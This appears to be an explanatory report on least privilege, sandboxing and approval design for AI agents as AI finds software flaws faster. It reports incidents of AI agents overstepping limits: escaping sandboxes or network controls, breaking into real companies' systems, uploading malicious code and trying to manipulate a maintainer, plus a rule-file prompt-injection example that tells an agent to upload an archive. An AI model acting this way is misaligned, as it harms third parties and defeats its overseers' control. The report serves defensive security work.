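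Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged the models' behaviour misaligned because they pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. It found no attempt at concealment in the four cases.

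OpenAI's network controls blocked direct connections, so its agents needed a flaw in a permitted service to get around them. Anthropic intended to keep its agents away from real systems, but nothing enforced that limit, so they could get out without exploiting a flaw. Better sandbox software or faster fixes for zero-days would not have helped Anthropic. Trying to open an outside website from inside the test environment before each run would probably have revealed the mistake.

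Telling a model that it is in a simulation also makes a working network block more important. A model that treats every target as fictional has less reason to hold back, so its training may offer little protection if the targets are real. The only remaining protection is then the security of other people's systems, some of which had weak passwords.

Meta and Google have also confirmed that their models entered real companies' systems during tests. CNN reported Meta's case in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026), and The Indian Express reported Google's in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026).

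## Does least privilege still help when AI finds unknown flaws quickly?

Least privilege still helps as long as a break-in doesn't also defeat the limits meant to contain it. AI makes break-ins more likely, so limits that hold prevent more damage, but AI also helps attackers find flaws in the software that enforces those limits. Which effect is larger depends on how the barriers fail.

### How common are zero-days?

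Google's threat researchers count a flaw as a zero-day if someone maliciously exploited it before a fix was public. By that definition, Charrier and colleagues counted 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025, both below the record of 100 in 2023. Attackers' use of zero-days then rose from an average of 8 a month in 2025 to 11 a month in the first eight months of 2026. These monthly averages are from Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), as reported in Markovic's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026). At the 2026 rate, the year's total would be about 130.

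Zero-days are still a tiny share of all flaws. The number of vulnerabilities disclosed each month doubled from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August, but Google saw attacks on only 0.23% of those disclosed this year. It counted 141 exploited flaws in eight months, compared with 127 in all of 2025, and suggests that known flaws account for most of the growth. Attackers may find it easier to have AI work out what a published fix repairs than to look for a new flaw.

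These counts include only attacks that somebody detected, so the true number of zero-days is higher by an unknown amount.

Nearly half of the 2025 zero-days were in business software and equipment. About half of those (21) were in security and networking products, which companies often use to keep attackers away from other systems.

### How quickly do attackers use a flaw?

Two common measures of how quickly attackers exploit flaws seem to conflict. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports Google's estimate that the average time between a fix and the first exploitation fell from 63 days in 2018 to −1 day in 2024 and about −7 days in 2025. A negative number means that attackers started, on average, before a fix was available. But Garrity (2026), in *VulnCheck State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, found a median of 80 days between a flaw's publication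 and evidence of its exploitation in the first half of 2026, down from 120 days in 2025.

Both can be true because the measures cover different sets of flaws, and a few zero-days that attackers used for months can pull an average below zero even if most flaws come into use much later. Faster discovery hasn't yet led to a matching rise in early attacks. In Garrity's data, attackers had exploited 23% of the flaws by the day of publication, a smaller share than in 2025. Attackers exploited about 200 flaws within 31 days of publication, roughly the same as in earlier periods, although the number of published flaws had grown by 45% in six months.

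Organisations are taking longer to fix known flaws. According to Information Security Buzz (2026), which summarises Verizon's annual study of data breaches, they fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on the US government's list of known exploited vulnerabilities in 2025, down from 38% a year earlier. The median time to fix one rose from 32 to 43 days. In the same study, 31% of breaches began with an exploited flaw and 13% with stolen credentials. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) reports that stolen credentials had ranked first in every previous year of the 19-year study.

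Verizon's data ends in October 2025, before the strongest hacking models existed. According to CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* (2026), Verizon's researchers think slow patching explains the change better than AI does, but they expect new models to make the problem worse.

### What can current models do?

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. According to CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, the model found and exploited zero-days in every major operating system and web browser, and it combined several flaws in a single attack.

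Finding a flaw and exploiting it are different skills, and Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviews the public evidence for each. To measure exploitation, Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests into one index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. Mythos 5, which followed in June, was modestly better than Mythos Preview.

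The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. Epoch AI found that the number of serious vulnerabilities at 21 organisations in May 2026 was 262% above the 2025 baseline. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for this work, so the organisations may simply have searched much harder. Earlier models were already good at finding flaws, and Mythos Preview's clearest advantages were fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws were serious.

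Better exploit development can increase risk even if the number of known flaws stays the same, because it can make an apparently harmless flaw dangerous. The root cause of PHP2Shell, for example, had no known exploit until researchers used AI to develop one.

Early assessments also found limits. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the UK's AI Security Institute reported a significant improvement on simulated attacks with many steps. Quinn notes that the institute could not determine whether the model could attack well-defended systems. In May, early users still had to direct such models and check their results, according to Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026). These assessments now look dated, since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems in July with nobody directing them.

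Criminals have started using AI this way too. The Next Web describes a group that used an AI model to find a zero-day and planned to exploit it in a mass attack. Google's researchers discovered the flaw and prevented the attack by reporting the flaw to the software's maker.

### The case that least privilege loses value

Software enforces most permission limits. If AI can find a flaw in any software, an attacker who faces five such limits can look for a flaw in each and get past them one at a time, so each limit only adds a step.

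Some evidence supports this. Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks both tried Mythos Preview on their own software and found that it could combine several minor flaws into a serious exploit. Severity ratings are often based on the assumption that combining flaws is hard. Chromium, for instance, gave a low rating to a possible sandbox escape that an attacker could use only after taking over the renderer. Dinaburg (2026) reported in *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* that an OpenAI model escaped from a virtual machine in a test at the security firm Trail of Bits.

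AI also weakens barriers that worked mainly by making attacks tedious. A human attacker may give up after a few days of failed attempts, but the agents at Hugging Face kept going after thousands of unsuccessful actions.

This argument assumes that an attacker skilled enough to pass the first barrier can probably pass the others, and that nobody intervenes in the meantime. It also assumes that there is always a barrier to break. But some limits remove access instead of guarding it, such as disconnecting the coding agent's mirror from the internet. An attacker who takes over the mirror then has to find another route online, and there may not be one.

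### The case that it gains value

If break-ins become more common, limiting what an attacker can reach after each one matters more. Epoch AI expects that making Mythos-level ability widely available would greatly increase successful attacks unless owners installed fixes much faster. Limits on an agent's permissions might then be useful every month instead of once a year.

The expected-loss formula for the coding agent shows when this argument holds. The table starts with the earlier example and then doubles the chance of a break-in. All the numbers are illustrative.

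| Chance of a break-in | Chance that the limit then fails | Expected loss without the limit | Expected loss with it | Loss the limit prevents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 20 | 2.9 | 17.1 |
| 0.4 | 0.1 | 40 | 5.8 | 34.2 |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 40 | 21 | 19 |
| 0.4 | 0.9 | 40 | 36.2 | 3.8 |

If AI doubles the number of break-ins and the limit on the agent's permissions works as well as before, the limit prevents twice as much loss. If the limit's failure rate also rises from 0.1 to 0.5, it still prevents more loss than before. Above a failure rate of 0.55, it prevents less than before, but still some.

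In the third row, the limit is more valuable, but the company's expected loss is 21 instead of 2.9. An increase in the value of least privilege therefore doesn't show that a company is safe.

This argument assumes that the flaw used to get in doesn't also remove the limit, and that getting past the limit takes a separate effort that can fail. The July incident supports that assumption for only some limits. OpenAI's rules against internet access and against agents working together both failed through the package service, while several of Hugging Face's narrower limits held despite the break-in.

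As AI gets better at finding flaws, least privilege therefore probably becomes more valuable where limits remove access altogether or are enforced by separate systems. It becomes less valuable where all the limits depend on one large program, because an attacker then needs to find only one flaw to bypass them.

### Can defenders find the flaws first?

Defenders have the same kind of AI, and sometimes get it earlier. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it also launched Project Glasswing, which limited the model to a few major technology companies, according to IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*. This was meant to let them secure their software before attackers had similar tools. Palo Alto Networks estimated that frontier models did a year's worth of its usual penetration testing in under three weeks.

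In May, Anthropic reported 23,019 findings from Claude, but by Garrity's count these had led to only 126 published vulnerabilities, one of which attackers had exploited. Garrity concludes that people have overhyped AI-assisted discovery. That may be too strong, because published vulnerabilities are an incomplete measure. Publication takes time, and Markovic points out that cloud providers often fix flaws on their own servers without publishing anything. Still, thousands of findings can exist long before the public sees a similar number of fixes.

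OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) describes a programme meant to help open-source projects, which often have few staff, with the later steps. OpenAI and Trail of Bits launched it in June. Trail of Bits' engineers worked with AI models on 19 projects, found hundreds of security issues and got dozens of fixes accepted. The engineers checked every finding by hand before sending it to a project, because the models still produced many false alarms. They also removed duplicates, corrected severity ratings and wrote fixes.

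Human checking is slow, but without it maintainers have to do the work. The PHP Foundation is receiving more bug reports but has about the same number of contributors, according to Whittaker. Large companies can release more fixes at once, but customers still have to install them. CyberScoop (2026) reports that Microsoft's July update covered 622 vulnerabilities, three times the previous record of 206, set in June.

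Disclosing a flaw protects customers who install the fix quickly, but it can also help attackers target the others for a while. In early 2026, an AI research agent found a serious flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software. One group of attackers was exploiting it within four days of its disclosure, and five more groups were doing so within a week.

Attackers don't seem to exploit most of the flaws that AI finds. Of 1,061 AI-found vulnerabilities that Garrity checked, attackers had exploited 14, or 1.3%, about the same rate as for other flaws. But AI-found flaws are more often dangerous. In Google's data, half let an attacker run code remotely, compared with 26% of other flaws. Google thinks this is largely because researchers tend to point AI at sensitive software.

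### The October 2026 PHP flaws

Many delays can occur between discovering a flaw and protecting a server. The PHP2Shell flaws, for example, were fixed 71 days after the first report of a working exploit. During that time, the maintainers helped the largest hosting companies prepare, so that many websites would be protected before attackers could study the fix. Whittaker credits this coordination with preventing a wave of break-ins.

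Smaller operators had a harder time. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that they spent the day of the release working out whether they ran PHP at all, where to get the fixed version and how to tell whether it was installed. Many servers were running outdated versions, according to Arghire. PHP also runs in routers, storage devices and other equipment with a web-based settings page, as Sanabria notes, and their owners may not know it is there. Sanabria considers these devices low risk if they aren't exposed to untrusted networks, so limiting who can reach a device protects it even when its owner can't install a fix.

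In the second week, Sanabria had seen evidence of exploitation only on decoy servers, and none of the public exploits appeared to work. Owners had extra time because the flaws were difficult to exploit. They may not have it in future, since exploitation is the skill in which Mythos Preview improved most clearly.

Even an owner who installed every fix on its release date would have been vulnerable for part of the autumn, because more flaws emerged after the first fix. On 26 October, Fadilpašić (2026), in *Experts reveal another major PHP2Shell bug*, reported a further flaw that would not get an emergency fix. In November, Arghire (2026), in *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path*, described another that reopened the same line of attack.

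Restricting the PHP worker's permissions would have limited the damage throughout this period, though it would not have protected the data the worker needs. Owners would not have had to redo the restrictions when the first fix turned out to be incomplete.

### Can the supply of exploitable flaws run out?

If defenders could find and fix every exploitable flaw in the coding agent's sandbox, its limits would hold against any software attack. Whether they can get close depends on how fast developers add flaws and how long the flaws survive. When both are steady, the average number present is:

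number of flaws = flaws added per year × average years each one survives

Suppose developers add 10 exploitable flaws a year and each survives for seven years. The software then has about 70 flaws at any time. If defenders find and fix each new flaw within a month, the average drops to about 0.8, and the software will often have none. But new flaws will keep appearing as long as developers keep changing the code.

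In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), the research organisation RAND studied more than 200 zero-day exploits and found that the exploits and the flaws behind them lasted an average of 6.9 years after initial discovery. RAND estimated that outsiders would find only about 5.7% of a given stock of these flaws in a year, so a flaw that a defender found and fixed was unlikely to be the one an attacker held. These figures date from a time when people did most of the searching for flaws.

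Some recent results suggest that flaws are surviving for less time. OpenAI's models found a 23-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD, so the backlog of undiscovered flaws goes back at least that far. They also found five exploitable flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, and Google fixed three of them within days of the flaws entering the code.

Separate groups may also now be finding the same flaws more often, as Calif and OpenAI did with PHP2Shell. In another case, two days before a hacking competition, Mozilla fixed a Firefox flaw that OpenAI had reported, and five of the six teams registered to attack Firefox withdrew. That suggests several of them were relying on the same flaw, though OpenAI doesn't detail their reasons. If attackers and defenders find the same flaws, each fix is more likely to take an exploit away from an attacker.

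But the supply of exploitable flaws grows when attackers learn to exploit a flaw that seemed harmless, as with PHP, or when a fix or new feature introduces another mistake. Stronger models may also find kinds of flaw that earlier ones missed, although Mozilla said Mythos Preview had found no entirely new kinds in its code.

A rise in disclosures can't settle the question. Microsoft's record July update could mean that AI is clearing a finite backlog or that the backlog is far larger than anyone thought. Four other kinds of evidence would be more informative:

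- **Fewer discoveries for the same effort.** A stronger model should find fewer serious flaws in code that earlier models have already searched. The closest example is curl, a widely used program for transferring data. Its developers had already used several AI scanners, and Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. But curl is among the most heavily audited programs in the world, so most software is probably in worse condition.
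- **Younger flaws.** If defenders are clearing the backlog, most new discoveries should be in recently written code.
- **Overlap between separate searches.** Suppose one team finds 40 flaws, another finds 30, and 24 are on both lists. If the searches are independent and all flaws are equally easy to find, the estimated total is 40 × 30 ÷ 24 = 50. The teams have found 46 between them, so about four remain. If only two flaws were on both lists, the estimate would be 600.
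- **Fewer zero-day attacks.** This is the most direct sign that attackers are running out of flaws, but Google's monthly count went up in 2026.

The overlap estimate is too optimistic if both teams use similar models, because the teams will miss many of the same flaws and the search will look more complete than it is. A low count of detected attacks can also be misleading, because attackers may be hiding better.

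The parts of an agent system's software will probably reach this point at different times. A small sandbox component that rarely changes is a good candidate to reach it early, since defenders can search all of it again with each new model. Harnesses are much further away. Researchers and companies disclosed more than 1,500 vulnerabilities in AI-related software in the first eight months of 2026, according to Google's data, and half of them were in frameworks for running agents.

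## What do restrictions cost, and which should come first?

Restrictions can slow an agent down, take up staff time and interrupt users with requests for approval. Removing access that the agent never needed causes the fewest of these problems and is the most dependable restriction, so a company should usually start there. The next step depends on whether the agent runs untrusted code, what data it can read and what it is used for.

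### Slower execution

The delay from sandboxing depends heavily on what the agent does. *Caging the Agents* (2026) describes healthcare agents running inside the gVisor sandbox. Opening a network connection took about 2 to 5 milliseconds longer, and reading files in sequence took roughly 20% to 40% longer. Neither made much difference, because each response from the AI model took 500 to 3,000 milliseconds.

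Slower file access would affect the coding agent more. If a ten-minute build spends two minutes reading files, a 40% slowdown in reading adds 48 seconds. *Sandlock* (2026) also warns that gVisor can cause compatibility problems for build tools that depend on fine details of system calls.

Startup time is one of the main drawbacks of using a microVM. *Tracekit Box* gives every job its own Firecracker microVM, which starts in the low hundreds of milliseconds. If startup takes 200 milliseconds, it would account for 80% of the total time for a Python command that runs for 50 milliseconds, but only about 0.03% for a ten-minute coding job. Starting a separate microVM for each job therefore adds little relative delay, but starting one for each command may add much more.

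Sandlock is designed for short commands and aims to start in under 10 milliseconds. It uses restrictions built into Linux, so it depends on the host's kernel, as an ordinary container does.

### Staff time and approval fatigue

Little published data exists on how much staff time goes into writing and updating permissions, but a rough estimate is possible for a particular limit. For example, if the company loads its mirror with a fixed set of packages, and engineers spend 20 minutes checking each of three new packages a week, the limit takes an hour of staff time weekly. It also delays any job waiting for a package.

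Asking users to approve actions as they come up avoids some of this planning, but it can cause approval fatigue, where people review requests less carefully as they accumulate. This happened with Claude Code's users. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, cautions that people may keep approving actions out of habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving, rather than because they trust the agent more.

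*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the action went ahead under automatic approval, which some users turn on to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, including some of the same reports, the prompt didn't give the user enough information. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code is in that file.

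*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares how products reduce the number of approval prompts. An "always allow" button saves the most effort but gradually widens the agent's access without the user noticing. Automatically approving anything inside a sandbox limits that access, but only if someone has configured the sandbox correctly. Some systems ask the user to approve a whole plan instead of each step. According to the paper, screening actions by risk is the only method claimed to combine low user fatigue with high security, but the paper reports finding no production system that uses it.

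*Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) tested approval designs on 97 harmless AgentDojo tasks. The agents completed all of them with an average of 0.75 approval prompts per task, which is seven or eight in a ten-task session. Simulated users answered the prompts, so the test didn't measure how tired real people would get.

The researchers also ran a simulation in which each prompt made the user more likely to approve the next one. When the user was asked only about payment amounts and new payees, attacks succeeded in 31% of sessions, and 25 of those 31 percentage points came from actions that no longer needed approval. Reducing the number of prompts therefore helps only if the remaining ones cover the dangerous actions.

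Users don't need to approve every change in advance if they can undo it later. Sandlock's design goals include capturing an agent's file changes so that the user can preview them and keep or discard them all. A payment or an upload to a stranger can't be undone this way, so advance approval is most useful for such actions.

### Three ways to find excess permissions

The company can give the agent no permissions at first and add one when a task needs it. This keeps the list of permissions short and makes someone justify each addition. However, *Let the Agent Do It?* points out that agents look for another way to finish a task after a refusal, so a missing permission doesn't always cause a visible failure. If the coding agent can't download a testing library, it might write a crude substitute, and nobody would learn why the tests are poor.

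**The company can record which permissions the agent uses and remove the rest.** *Aletheia* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers have built policies this way for Android apps and Linux containers. But the record can miss permissions that are necessary but rarely used. For example, the coding agent may need a particular permission only to withdraw a faulty release. If one job in 100 needs that permission, there is a 37% chance that it won't appear in a record of 100 jobs, and about a 5% chance that it won't appear in a record of 300. Rare jobs are often emergencies, when a missing permission does the most harm. Before removing anything, the company should ask its engineers about such jobs and arrange for someone to grant the permissions temporarily.

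A record can also include too much, because it contains everything the agent did, not just what the task required. If the agent read a password file while looking for a setting, the new policy would allow it to read that file again.

One way to check whether an agent needs a right is to remove it and repeat the task. If the task still succeeds, the agent may not have needed that right. This method, which Aletheia uses, takes more computing time but tests the need directly.

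### The Aletheia study

Aletheia checks rule files, which give coding agents a project's conventions, such as how to run its tests. An attacker who can change a rule file can hide instructions in it. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to rename a function, and the rule file tells the agent to upload an archive to an outside server first. Aletheia tests the file in four steps:

1. A language model translates the file's requests into a list of permissions. The upload needs three: reading the archive, running the transfer program and connecting to the server.
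2. Aletheia creates one sandbox with every permission on the list, then one more for each permission, with only that permission removed. All the sandboxes allow the basic access the task needs, such as editing the source code.
3. The agent attempts the same task in each sandbox, starting from the same files. The rule file doesn't change, so the agent still reads the upload instruction even where the sandbox blocks the connection.
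4. Aletheia runs the same tests on the code from each sandbox. If the code passes both with and without a permission, the task didn't need it, and Aletheia flags the rule file as suspicious.

Before drawing that conclusion, Aletheia checks that removing the permission reduced the agent's access. Taking away the right to read one file changes nothing if the agent can still read everything in its folder.

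Aletheia flagged all 314 rule files that contained attacks and three of 85 harmless ones. Testing a harmless file took an average of 44 seconds and cost about $0.22.

These results come from one task, renaming a function, and one model, GPT-5.5. A permission that is useless for renaming may be essential for publishing a release, so Shi and colleagues recommend testing rule files on the kinds of task they were written for. The perfect detection rate also doesn't cover attacks that need no extra access. If a rule file contained an instruction to add a subtle flaw to the code the agent was already editing, there would be no extra permission to remove, and the code might still pass its tests.

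The company could use the same method on the coding agent's own permissions. With ten permissions and 20 past tasks, it would need 220 runs, 11 for each task. A failed run wouldn't prove that the missing permission was necessary, because agents sometimes fail for other reasons. Two permissions can also substitute for each other, so that each looks unnecessary but the task fails if both are removed. The company should therefore test the shortened list as a whole before adopting it.

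### A suggested order for the coding agent

This order starts with steps that take little effort and help no matter which flaw an attacker finds. Steps that depend more on complicated software come later. The order is a judgement based on how such systems fail, not on measurements.

| Step | Main threat | Sign that it has failed |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Remove credentials the agent doesn't need | An attacker or the agent uses them to enter other systems | A search of a new sandbox finds a working key |
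| 2. Limit the token to one branch of one repository and make it expire with the job | Misuse of the token, during the job or later | The code-hosting site accepts it for another repository or after the job ends |
| 3. Give each job its own identity | A break-in spreads from one job to others | Two jobs share a name in the logs, or an identity remains active after its job |
| 4. Give the mirror a fixed set of packages and disconnect it from the internet | An exploit of the mirror gives the agent internet access | The mirror contacts an outside address or contains a package nobody approved |
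| 5. Replace the container with a microVM | An exploit of the host's kernel | An unknown program or changed file appears on the host |
| 6. Add a second outbound block on a separate machine, with a separate administrator login | Data leaves after the first network filter fails | A test connection to an outside address succeeds with the first filter turned off |
| 7. Install fixes and test every limit | Known flaws and configuration mistakes | An old version is still running, or a forbidden action succeeds |

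In the first step, the company needs to search for more than passwords. *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) also counts software access keys, access granted through another account, and sessions that are already logged in. A search for passwords alone could miss a browser that is logged in to the company's cloud account.

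In the second step, limiting what the token can do matters more than shortening its life. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) recommends replacing long-lived secrets with credentials that expire when the job is complete. Expiry stops an attacker from using a stolen token next week, but not straight away. Restricting the token to one branch also limits what an attacker can do with it immediately.

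Separate identities let the company cancel one job's access without stopping the others, though they don't prevent a break-in. The Australian guidance also recommends keeping a register of approved agents and keys, and denying access to any that aren't on it. Standards for this are still developing. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (February 2026), NIST asked how organisations might identify agents and what information was essential. In a later post, it advised building on existing identity standards and practices.

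Restricting the mirror should come before strengthening the sandbox, because a stronger sandbox would not have blocked the route that OpenAI's agents used on 8 July. If the company can't accept the delay in adding packages, it could turn off the mirror's unused functions instead, but that would be less effective.

The coding agent already has a network filter, so the sixth step adds a second one. A company whose agent has no filter should add one before upgrading the sandbox. The second filter should also cover the mirror. Forbidden traffic that reaches the second filter is a warning that the first has failed.

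Installing fixes is last in the table because the work never ends, but an urgent fix shouldn't wait for the other six steps. In July, OpenAI's agents used a public exploit for a known Linux flaw to take over a machine.

To test the limits, an engineer can try from inside the sandbox to open an outside website, read another project's files, use the token on a second repository and request an unapproved package. Every attempt should fail. If they all do, those limits are on and correctly configured, but the software that enforces them may still have zero-days. An update can change the settings, so the engineer should repeat the tests after each one.

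### When the order changes

**Some agents have no secrets but run untrusted code**, such as data-analysis scripts submitted by strangers. The first two steps do little for these agents, so the sandbox and the outbound block should come first. They protect other customers' data on the host and stop the scripts from attacking other systems. Before choosing this order, the company should check that the agent has no secrets. Hugging Face's workers could request credentials from the machines they ran on, which a search of the workers' files alone wouldn't have found.

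A stronger sandbox adds little protection for an agent that has wide data access but can't run code, such as an office assistant that reads email and contracts and makes payments, because an injected instruction can do harm through functions the assistant is allowed to use. The company should first limit which data the assistant can read, who it can send data to and how much it can pay.

The Australian guidance gives the example of a purchasing agent with broad access to email, contracts and financial systems. An attacker takes over a minor tool connected to the agent, inherits the agent's access, and uses it to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because every action appears under the agent's trusted identity.

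Payment limits need to cover totals as well as single amounts. In the tests reported in *Approve What, Exactly?*, an attack that split one payment into small pieces always succeeded without a limit on the total and never succeeded with one.

For an agent being tested for hacking ability, blocking outbound connections should come first, and someone should check the block before every run. *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue* (Bhushan, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute ran a hacking challenge 122 times with several models. In ten of those runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet. One agent tried to contribute malicious code to a public open-source project, and another tried to manipulate a maintainer into giving approval.

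The agents did not need to escape a sandbox to do any of this, because the institute had not restricted their internet access, as ICAEW's *Cyber roundup* notes. Such actions occurred in 8% of runs here. At that rate, 50 similar runs would almost certainly include at least one.

According to ICAEW, the institute said in its incident report that human review was critical to limiting the damage, and that human vigilance matters more than technical barriers when agents are more capable. The second claim is doubtful as a general rule, given how people respond to repeated approval requests. In this case, a working outbound block would have stopped all 19 actions without anyone having to notice them.

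After the outbound block, the priority for such a test is to isolate or remove every service the agents can reach, because these agents are the most likely to find a flaw in one.

### How official guidance compares

Official guidance recommends most of the same steps but rarely ranks them. The Australian document, written jointly with agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, recommends more than 100 practices. It groups them by whether someone is designing, developing, deploying or operating an agent, but doesn't indicate which matter most. It is stricter than the suggested order in advising organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, which might exclude an agent that edits a company's main product.

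The NCSC's interim advice of August 2026 is that an organisation should first assess how much autonomy the agent needs and what could go wrong, then choose further controls based on that assessment. The order of controls can therefore differ between agents, as it does in the three cases above. For higher-risk uses, the NCSC recommends a robust sandbox and a network that blocks connections by default. Quinn reports that it also encourages several layers of isolation and regular checks of their configuration. Formal guidance will eventually replace this advice.

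*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, published by NIST, NSA and CISA in October 2026, lists ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, which the US government calls "super intelligence" agents. The practices follow the order of an incident, from preparation to public reporting. Least privilege is the first technical control on the list, followed by single-use infrastructure and limits on communication between agents, but the document doesn't say that earlier items are more important. It tells organisations to expect that agents will "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities", which is a reason not to rely on any single enforcer. It also recommends having both people and AI systems attack the controls before use, but using AI only where a stray action couldn't harm critical systems.

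CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, gives a different order in *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks*, an alert dated 30 November 2026. It lists reducing internet exposure, installing fixes and strengthening logins before least privilege. The alert is about criminals and other outsiders who use AI to attack organisations, so it makes sense to start with measures that keep them out. The coding agent already has access to internal systems, so a company that runs one needs to plan for both outside attackers and the agent itself.

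The guidance also covers how to stop an agent quickly, which the seven steps leave out. The company should set up a way to do this before the agent's first job, because it can help against all three threats. The NCSC's advice includes cutting the agent's network access and its connection to the model. If the model runs on another machine, cutting that connection stops the agent even when an attacker controls the agent's own machine. Any malicious code already running there would continue, however.
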